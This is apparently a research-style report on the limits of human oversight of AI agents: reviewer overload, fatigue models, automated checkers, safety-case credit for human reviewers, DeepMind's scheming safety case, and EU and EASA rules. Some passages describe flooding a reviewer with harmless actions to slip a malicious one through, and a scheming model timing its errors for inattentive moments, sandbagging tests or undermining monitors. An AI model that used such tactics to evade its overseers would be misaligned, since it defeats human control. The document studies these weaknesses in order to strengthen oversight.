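Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that received a human comment still rose by about two-thirds, although their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without comment. We would expect this if each reviewer could read only a limited amount carefully and simply approved the rest. But approving without comment isn't always careless, since a small, correct change may not need one.

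He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden increase in faulty code getting through, which suggests that overload had not ruined the reviews. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change went live, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code repository. The merge rate, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, also fell slightly, and this is mild evidence against the idea that reviewers approved everything.

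These measures could still miss a real decline, and He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. Although reverts fell as a share of the total, the number per developer grew by about 40%, so customers may have encountered more faulty changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the data don't show whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI. Security flaws that nobody has noticed also don't lead to reverts.

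It is also unclear why the results stayed stable. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human review may never have caught many faults at this company. The study can't separate these explanations because it tracked review at one company over time and had no similar company without AI to compare it with. If the automated reviewers caught the faults, a developer who wants to cite such results as evidence of safety needs evidence about those reviewers' error rate, and the presence of human reviewers adds little.

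### Do reviewers neglect AI-written code?

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month at this company. People were as likely to review the AI-authored ones as the others, wrote about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably explain most of it. For contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.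 Their colleagues were already checking them less in early 2024, when the study could detect no AI-written pull requests. Both studies suggest that human review declines more because some people submit so much than because reviewers trust AI-written code.

Automated review tools do not eliminate the volume problem, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed developers. Its interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI reviewers because they already have too many pull requests. The tools also add some checking, since 89% of surveyed developers said they check whether the AI comments on a pull request are valid.

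### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people can carefully review only a limited number of actions, asking them to approve more could make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a simple model to find out when that happens.

The model has a guard and a reviewer. The guard is a program that gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the action run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer. Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests:

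reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

Reliability stays at 1 until the number of requests exceeds the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action through the 25th request, but the share caught falls to half by the 50th and is a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Turan tested this on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to be difficult. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should never run. Dangerous actions could get through if the guard never escalated them or if the reviewer was too tired to stop them.

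| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More escalation can reduce safety because each request uses attention that the reviewer may need for a later one. Suppose the guard sends an extra request that has a 5% chance of being dangerous, when the reviewer's reliability is 0.8. On average, the reviewer catches 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 more dangerous requests. But the extra request also moves each later request back one place, which lowers the reviewer's reliability on each by 0.02 until reliability reaches its floor. If ten of the requests affected are dangerous, the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average, a loss five times the gain.

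Escalating fewer actions helps only if the actions the guard stops escalating are much less likely to be dangerous than the ones it still escalates. If every action were equally likely to be dangerous, escalating everything would be safest, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five.

A designer who ignores fatigue will choose the wrong threshold. Turan also calculated the best threshold for a reviewer who never tires, counting a missed catastrophic action as 50 times as bad as a needless request. The answer was to escalate almost everything, but under the fatigue model that is worse than escalating about two-thirds.

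An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a cautious guard escalated 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a more selective guard that escalated 26%, the attack had no chance of success until there were about 100 harmless actions. After that, the reviewer began to tire with this guard too, so it delayed the attack but didn't stop it.

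### Do real reviewers tire in this way?

Turan's results describe a formula, not people. The formula assumes that the reviewer's reliability declines as requests accumulate, which guarantees that too many requests will do harm at some point if the guard can rank risks. It counts requests but ignores how long each takes, and it assumes the reviewer never recovers after a break. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the percentages in the table do not apply to a real team. Turan states most of these limits and proposes a human study that, to Turan's knowledge, would be the first to measure a fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions.

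Studies of other kinds of warning suggest that attention declines with repetition. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer security warnings over a working week. Attention fell with repeated exposure and recovered only partly between days. The clinicians in Ancker's study also became less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a patient's visit. These results support a falling curve, but neither study found a fixed capacity or a floor of one in five. The recovery between days also suggests that the timing of requests matters, and Turan's model leaves timing out.

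Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the reviewers were simulated, the figure is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree. But an organisation that wants to measure what share of errors its overseers catch first has to decide what counts as an error, and for many agent actions that will be a matter of judgement.

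### The case that agents degrade their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills it requires, and they partly blame how developers design agents. Users must pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, correct and wise. The evidence they need is scattered across the agent's plans, written reasoning, tool choices and messages between its components. Designers usually show this material in the order the software produces it, which may not be the order in which a person could understand it.

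People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, and the developer is then the last safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that poor oversight could feed back into training. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim, and a developer who treats approval as a sign of success trains the next version to produce more of them. Those plans are even easier to approve without thought, so the overseer checks them even less carefully. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as what people approve differs from what they would approve after looking carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present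 this loop as a possibility and do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a plan is unfolding. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's data give the objection some support, since experienced users change how they supervise agents, but it isn't known whether this helps them catch more errors.

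Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but note that explanations take time and attention to read, and may be wrong or discourage independent thought. Some people also expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that AI trained on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people who provide them.

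The argument is strongest in its claim that agents require too much of their users' attention, which the field data also suggest. It is weaker on lasting damage. One of its supporting studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is very different from supervising an agent.

### Fewer prompts and automated checks

Agent developers agree with part of this criticism and have responded by asking people for approval less often. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that manually approving every action adds friction without necessarily making an agent safer. Its engineers have tried two ways to replace most approval prompts.

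The simpler method is a *sandbox*, a set of limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach. The agent acts freely inside the limits and needs permission only to go beyond them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In Turan's model, the same cut would mean that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 faced 16 prompts a day instead of 100 and never tired. But this holds only if the sandbox works, and the agent can still make mistakes inside the limits.

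The other method is *auto mode*, in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. It blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside what the user asked for, and the agent must then try another approach. The user finds out only if the agent is blocked repeatedly. Anthropic published the following error figures with the feature in 2026.

| Test | Number of cases | Error rate |
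|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked by mistake | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's instructions, missed | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 5.7% |

The middle row is the most relevant to safety and the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Whether such a checker makes an agent safer depends on what it replaces. It is clearly safer than having all prompts turned off, but it could be less safe than a user who reads every prompt carefully, and Anthropic did not present it as a substitute for careful human review of critical systems. Most users are probably somewhere in between. To find out whether the checker makes agents safer for them, Anthropic would have to measure how many of the same 52 actions people would have approved.

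People cannot approve every action when agents run at the largest scale. According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action before it ran, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000 actions. At five seconds per decision, human review would have required nearly 9,000 full-time staff, while Anthropic's whole workforce is just over 3,500, according to Inc. Russia.

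The screening blocked at least 21,000 actions over the month, or almost 700 a day. Investigating these blocks alone, at five minutes each, would take about 11 people working full time. Anthropic's figure is a block rate, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the screening let through or how many harmless ones it stopped.

### Reports that fall on outsiders

Sandboxes and automated checks reduce oversight work for the person who runs an AI agent, but some of it still falls to people who never chose to use one. The best-known example is the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to them, and until early 2026 a report of a real flaw could earn a cash reward.

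Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, estimated in a blog post, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated nonsense and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Each report typically occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. At one real vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team was spending 30 to 240 person-hours for each one it confirmed.

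A language model can write a convincing report in a minute, but a maintainer has to read the code to refute it, and the sender does none of that work. Maintainers can't safely ignore doubtful-looking reports, because one may describe a serious flaw in software that much of the internet relies on. Like the police officers who moved Waymo's cars, they do work created by an AI system whose staffing plan doesn't include them.

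Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send poor reports. Stenberg did not object to AI as such. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers had sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026, Stenberg was writing that a flood of reports, many of them very good, had largely replaced the nonsense, and that he was spending hours a day on them. A correct report can take longer to handle than a bogus one because someone has to write, test and release the fix.

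## How much protection may a safety case credit to a human overseer?

In the process industries, a safety case can usually credit a person with stopping at most nine dangerous events in ten. To claim more, a company has to design and maintain the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety system. Even then, the British regulator doubts that anyone can do better than 99 in 100. These limits come from plants where trained operators answer alarms, and people who oversee AI systems often have a harder job.

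### A person as a protective layer

Engineers treat the operator as one of several *protection layers*, safeguards that can each stop an accident. Each layer has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years if nothing intervened. An operator who misses one high-level alarm in ten reduces the overflow rate to once in a hundred years, and adding an automatic valve that fails one time in a hundred reduces it further, to once in 10,000 years. The operator's *risk reduction factor*, the inverse of the probability of failure on demand, is 10.

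The same calculation can be applied to a person who reviews AI outputs. The radiologists who missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare reduced the number of undetected cancers by a factor of just over three (1 ÷ 0.3).

Multiplying the probabilities that each layer will fail is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the fault that fills the tank also silences the alarm, the operator offers no protection. Guidance from IEC (2003) on IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, therefore says that the sensor triggering a credited alarm can't be part of the automatic safety system that the alarm backs up, or a control sensor whose failure could cause the emergency. An AI agent that writes the summary its reviewer relies on would break a similar rule, because the agent that made an error would also supply the information the reviewer uses to catch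 it.

### The factor-of-ten limit

According to the IEC guidance, the credit for an operator's response depends on how quickly the operator must act and how complex the task is. A company can claim credit of up to a factor of 10 without following the full standard, but it should document the response, show that there is enough time for it and train the operator. Above 10, the standard applies to the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses. The Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, cites a later edition of the standard and uses the same threshold.

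HSE also assumes that the operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. It says a failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work.

These figures make it hard to claim a risk reduction factor of more than 10. For such a claim, EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* requires the whole function, including the operator, to fail less than one time in ten. An operator who fails at HSE's typical rate of one in ten already reaches that limit. If the sensor, display and valve together fail 2% of the time, the whole function fails about 12% of the time, which is a factor of about 8.5.

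HSE's conditions for such alarms also show why the credit is limited. The operator should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and the alarm should stand out from all others. The company should also state and verify its claims about the operator's workload and performance, which is close to an assurance requirement on oversight workload.

Overseers of AI systems seldom have a fixed response to follow. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. HSE's best figure is a poor fit for this role, and a developer would need evidence to claim even its typical figure.

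### Estimating the chance of error

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely a person is to fail at a particular task. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how analysts should apply it.

The analyst first divides the task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking from reading the indicators to deciding what to do, and action, such as pressing a button. The starting probability of error is 1 in 1,000 for action and, in the method's 2005 manual, 1 in 100 for diagnosis. The analyst then rates eight conditions and multiplies the starting value by a number for each. The manual gives these multipliers for the effect of time, stress and complexity on diagnosis:

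| Condition | Normal | Worse | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Slightly more than required: × 1 | Only just enough: × 10 | Less than required: failure is certain |
| Stress, including excessive workload | Normal: × 1 | High: × 2 | Extreme: × 5 |
| Complexity | Normal: × 1 | Moderate: × 2 | High: × 5 |

Take a reviewer with only just enough time, high stress and a moderately complex case. The multipliers come to 40, which would raise the error probability from 1% to 40%. When several conditions are bad, the method applies a correction that keeps the result below 100%:

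error probability = 0.01 × 40 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) ≈ 0.29

Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same influence twice. If the reviewer is under stress only because the queue leaves no spare time, the analyst should count only time. The estimate would then be 10%, assuming normal complexity. A safety case could therefore credit this reviewer with a factor of 10 or of less than 4, depending on what the analyst thinks is causing the trouble.

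Time needs particular care when requests queue. Suppose the twelve AI agents in the earlier queueing example each need an answer within ten minutes. In that model, 37% of answers arrive late, even though the mean wait of 8 minutes and the mean answer time of 2 minutes add up to only ten. Each late answer is a certain failure. With ten agents, which would satisfy the 70% ceiling on utilisation, 19% of answers are still late. With eight agents, the share falls to just under 10%, which leaves almost no room for mistakes in the answers that arrive on time.

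SPAR-H was built for nuclear control rooms, where crews have detailed procedures and long training, so its numbers may not apply to someone checking an AI agent's code. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method developed by NRC staff. The NRC lists 20 influences for this method, including multitasking, interruption and mental fatigue, which are closer to the problems faced by someone overseeing an AI. HSE is cautious about all such methods. In its 2020 guidance, it declines to say how reliable an analyst should assume an operator to be, and notes that human reliability assessment requires expertise and is itself open to error.

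### Adding a second reviewer

Adding another reviewer may not get a developer past the limit of 10, because whatever misled the first reviewer may also mislead the second. If each misses one error in ten, they both miss only one in a hundred when their failures are independent. SPAR-H borrows its five levels of *dependence* from an older method called THERP, which also supplies the formulas behind this table.

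| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first missed | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

With high dependence, two reviewers together have a risk reduction factor of 18 instead of 100. With complete dependence, the second adds nothing.

Whaley and colleagues trace dependence to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one task to the next. Misleading feedback or a heavy workload can cause it. They regard dependence between separate tasks as the exception and want analysts to give a psychological reason before assuming it. Dependence is likely when someone checks a colleague's work without using a form and the two know and trust each other.

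The analyst also has good reason to assume that two reviewers' errors are dependent if both read the same AI-written explanation, since both will see any persuasive mistake in it. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students resisted a faulty aid no better than individuals did. A second reviewer adds more protection if they start from the raw logs, because information from another source can correct the mistake.

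### When a fault overloads the reviewers

An AI system's fault can produce more errors and also leave its reviewers less able to catch them. Imagine a system that runs normally 99% of the time. In that state, 1 output in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. During the remaining 1% of the time, a fault makes 1 output in 10 harmful, and the overloaded reviewers catch only 40%. If the system produces outputs at a constant rate, a million of them divide as follows:

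| State | Outputs | Harmful | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 990,000 | 990 | 891 | 99 |
| Fault | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 1,291 | 699 |

About 7 in every 10,000 outputs are harmful and get past the reviewers. An analyst who averaged the catch rate over time would estimate only about 2 in 10,000. The reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs for 99% of the time and 40% for the other 1%, which averages 89.5%. Applied to all 1,990 harmful outputs, that rate leaves 209 uncaught. Even with correct measurements, the analyst would have understated the risk more than threefold.

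Weighting the catch rate by time is a mistake when half the errors occur in 1% of the time. Weighted by errors, the catch rate is 65%, and the reviewers' risk reduction factor is below 3 instead of nearly 10. A safety case avoids this mistake by giving a separate catch rate for each state, including the fault state.

The example also suggests that spending on spare staff would prevent more harm than spending on training. Training that raised the normal catch rate from 90% to 99% would stop 89 more harmful outputs per million. Spare staff who kept the catch rate at 90% during faults would stop 500 more, though they would have little to do most of the time.

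### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind relies on human oversight in a less numerical way. It argues that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to Google DeepMind, a model would need some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do this, and tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro has neither. The stealth requirement rests on an analogy with employees. Google DeepMind reasons that if ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from severely harming a company, a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill.

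Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and then looking for reasons to doubt any of these, called *defeaters*. They also wrote three counter-cases (structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow), including one about human oversight.

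Their first objection was that DeepMind had not said what the oversight consists of. The case does not specify the reviewers' roles, their power to approve or refuse an action, how quickly they can intervene, or how they would shut the model down. Without these details, nobody can estimate a catch rate or check whether the reviewers could sustain it.

The reviewers also considered the analogy with employees weak. AI systems work faster and at a larger scale, and may produce more than people can realistically check. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Commercial pressure also encourages a company to loosen its checks. Barrett and colleagues also cited automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure as predictable weaknesses of human oversight. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

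Barrett and colleagues gave three historical cases as evidence that ordinary oversight can fail even when little stealth is involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The third case was the trading loss at the French bank Société Générale.

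The CrowdStrike outage is the strongest example, and it is hard to reconcile with a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. One change that passed the company's normal controls caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The Société Générale trader hid his positions with fictitious trades, so his case shows at most that moderate stealth can be enough to cause such harm.

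DeepMind had already acknowledged part of this criticism. In its safety case, it noted that staff might trust AI more than people and oversee it less closely, but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

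The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment, and praised DeepMind for publishing a case clear enough to criticise. They claimed only that the argument had not yet ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model would cause it.

### Systems that can predict their overseers

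All the estimates so far assume that errors are accidents that happen regardless of who is watching. This assumption is less safe if the system can predict what its overseers will pay attention to, because its errors may then cluster where people are least likely to look.

If a reviewer catches 95% of errors for the first nine-tenths of the working day and 45% in the last tenth, when tired, the average catch rate is 90%. If errors arrive at random times, one in ten gets through. If they all arrive in the last tenth of the day, 55% get through, and the reviewer's risk reduction factor falls from 10 to less than 2. The safety case would therefore need to use the catch rate at the weakest moment the system can identify, rather than the average.

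Planting test errors at random times would not reveal the problem, because it measures the same average. Unpredictable extra checks help more, because a system cannot time its errors to avoid them.

Even if the system intends none of this, the same link between errors and inattention could arise from the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which a developer trains a model on what reviewers approve.

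A developer could justify using averages by showing that the system cannot predict or exploit its overseers. DeepMind attempts something close to this in its safety case, but Barrett and colleagues found that the test results only weakly confirm that the model would lack the relevant abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests examined essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task. The developer would also have to rule out the possibility that the model failed such tests deliberately.

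Human oversight can also change over time. Barrett and colleagues argue that if AI systems help to write the monitors and logs that people later use to oversee AI, a misaligned system could attack that oversight. A catch rate measured before AI systems took on this work would no longer be reliable evidence.

### The value of imperfect review

One could object that this is too hard on human reviewers. In the example of the overloaded team, exhausted reviewers still stopped 400 of the 1,000 harmful outputs during the fault. Over a million outputs, they reduced uncaught errors from 1,990 to 699. A developer who removed them because they fell short of a tenfold reduction would nearly triple the number of uncaught errors.

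The objection is right unless the developer weakens another safeguard because the reviewers are there. Suppose the developer also has an automatic filter that stops 80% of harmful outputs in both states. The filter alone would let 398 through. A developer using the mistaken average would expect the reviewers alone to let only 209 through, and might remove the filter to save money. The reviewers would actually let 699 through, making the system more dangerous than it would be with the filter alone. Keeping both would leave about 140, provided that the filter and the reviewers do not tend to miss the same errors.

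Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good outputs or replacing correct answers with wrong ones. As in Turan's model, an extra check can leave them too tired for a more important one.

A cautious developer can keep the reviewers but claim little or no credit for them. Process plants treat alarms similarly. HSE notes that alarm systems are not normally classed as safety-related, but that they make a plant safer because operators who respond to them reduce how often the automatic safety systems have to act.

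## What do current laws and regulators require of developers and operators?

The law can require developers to provide for human oversight even when their safety case does not rely on human reviewers. The broadest such law is the EU's AI Act, but neither of its main articles on oversight limits how much work an overseer may have. Europe's aviation regulator has proposed more detailed rules for AI. The firmest limits on staffing come from other rules, such as those for nuclear control rooms and small drones.

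### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act divides the duties between a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer*, which uses it. For the tool that flags bleeding on head scans, the provider would be the software company and the deployer the hospital. The oversight duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in medical devices, recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

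Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The provider has to make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", through features built into the system, measures that the deployer carries out, or both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

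Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, as Bauer (2026) summarises it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Article 26 also requires that these staff have the "necessary support". The deployer must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act mentions workload. A regulator could still argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system that sends its overseers more requests than they can review, or that a deployer with too few staff has not given them the necessary support. No court has tested these arguments, because the duties do not yet apply. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. The provider therefore largely determines how many outputs need checking and the deployer decides how many people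 check them, but neither article expressly requires anyone to compare the two.

The rules on instructions for use have a similar gap. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures and to state what computing power and hardware the system needs, but not how many hours of human attention it needs.

Article 14 does set a minimum number of reviewers in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks make the reviewers' judgments less dependent on each other. But EU or national law can waive the rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the most sensitive uses of the technology.

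The Act's preamble goes further than its articles in places. It calls for limits that the system cannot override and for mechanisms that help overseers decide when and how to intervene, but only "where appropriate". *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, takes this to mean that lawmakers did not intend to require these features of every provider.

### The 2026 delay and the missing standard

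The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Omnibus left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

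According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in use before these dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a hospital installs a tool in 2027 and doubles the number of scans it processes in 2029, the design probably hasn't changed, although the radiologists might have twice as much checking to do.

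Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on human oversight. Following a standard is voluntary, but if this one included workload, most providers would have a strong reason to measure workload. The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. The duties will take effect on the new dates even if the oversight standard is not ready.

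The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The Act requires the Commission to explain how to apply Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists draft guidelines from May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk and final guidelines from July on transparency, but none on human oversight.

A system in the listed areas may fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence a decision, so a company might add a person to the process and claim that the person decides. Bauer reports that this argument fails under the draft guidelines on classification if the person cannot in fact overturn the output. The argument would be harder to assess if the person had the authority to overturn the output but no time to read it.

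### Two ways to check compliance

Until a standard exists, a provider has to decide what evidence shows that people can effectively oversee its system. Langer and colleagues compare having an auditor work through a checklist with having researchers watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct the system's errors. The table lists the paper's example checklist items, reworded as questions, beside questions that a test might answer.

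| Requirement | Checklist | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Has someone told the overseer about it? | How often does the overseer accept a wrong output? |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Has the overseer had adequate training? | Does the overseer recognise cases the system handles badly? |
| Ability to intervene | Is there a stop button? | Does the overseer stop the system in time? |

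The two approaches can give different results because a checklist covers what the organisation has provided, and only a test measures whether reviewers catch errors. In an invented example, a company's AI system rejects job applicants, and a reviewer checks 400 rejections in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The company passes the checklist because the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and can reverse any decision. In a test, the reviewer catches 6 of 20 wrongful rejections. When the company cuts the load to 100 a day, the reviewer catches 15 of 20, but the checklist result stays the same.

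Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money but would not help in this example, where the checklist result is clear but wrong. A high workload would be a better trigger for a test.

Testing requires people trained in experimental methods, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. For some errors there is no agreed right answer, because a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Small companies may struggle to pay for testing. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

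The EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so even a well-run test would not produce a pass or a fail. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. A provider that has to choose its own method will probably choose a cheap one.

### EASA's levels of AI

According to Mondaq, the AI Act applies to civil aviation only to a limited extent and relies on aviation law to adopt the Act's requirements. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is therefore writing AI rules that correspond to the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

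EASA first grades how authority is divided between the AI system and its user, where *authority* means being able to decide without the other's approval. The table follows EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02), except for level 0, which comes from a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI system does | The user's authority |
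|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts, while the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence, while the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
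| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

A manufacturer assigns the system the highest level it can reach, and chooses the higher level if in doubt. The level helps determine which of EASA's objectives apply. Unlike the failure classes for large aeroplanes, the level does not rise with the work the system creates. A level 2A system that makes a decision every few seconds could exhaust a user who uses their authority to check each one, while a level 3A system might need attention once a month. Users have less to do per system at the higher levels, but an operator may respond by giving each user more systems to supervise.

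### Workload and human error in EASA's guidance

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance for manufacturers who want to prepare for future rules. Its chapter on human factors lists workload management as a theme but has no section on it, and workload appears instead in objectives on other topics. Under these objectives, the interface should keep mental effort low, and the system should adapt its communication to the user's state, including workload and fatigue. For example, it might display a message rather than speak it when a pilot is busy talking to air traffic control. This makes each message easier to absorb but does not limit the number of messages. The system would also have to detect when its user is overloaded, which is difficult to do reliably from bodily signals.

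In its guidance, EASA expects users to follow wrong outputs more often as systems move from level 1B to 2A and 2B. Users may also leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it. EASA predicts that slips, such as pressing the wrong button, will matter more because users will have to acknowledge and approve more of what the system does. Permission prompts create a similar problem for people who supervise coding agents. To address these errors, EASA asks manufacturers to test systems with users, design the systems to tolerate mistakes, and give users a chance to notice and correct an error.

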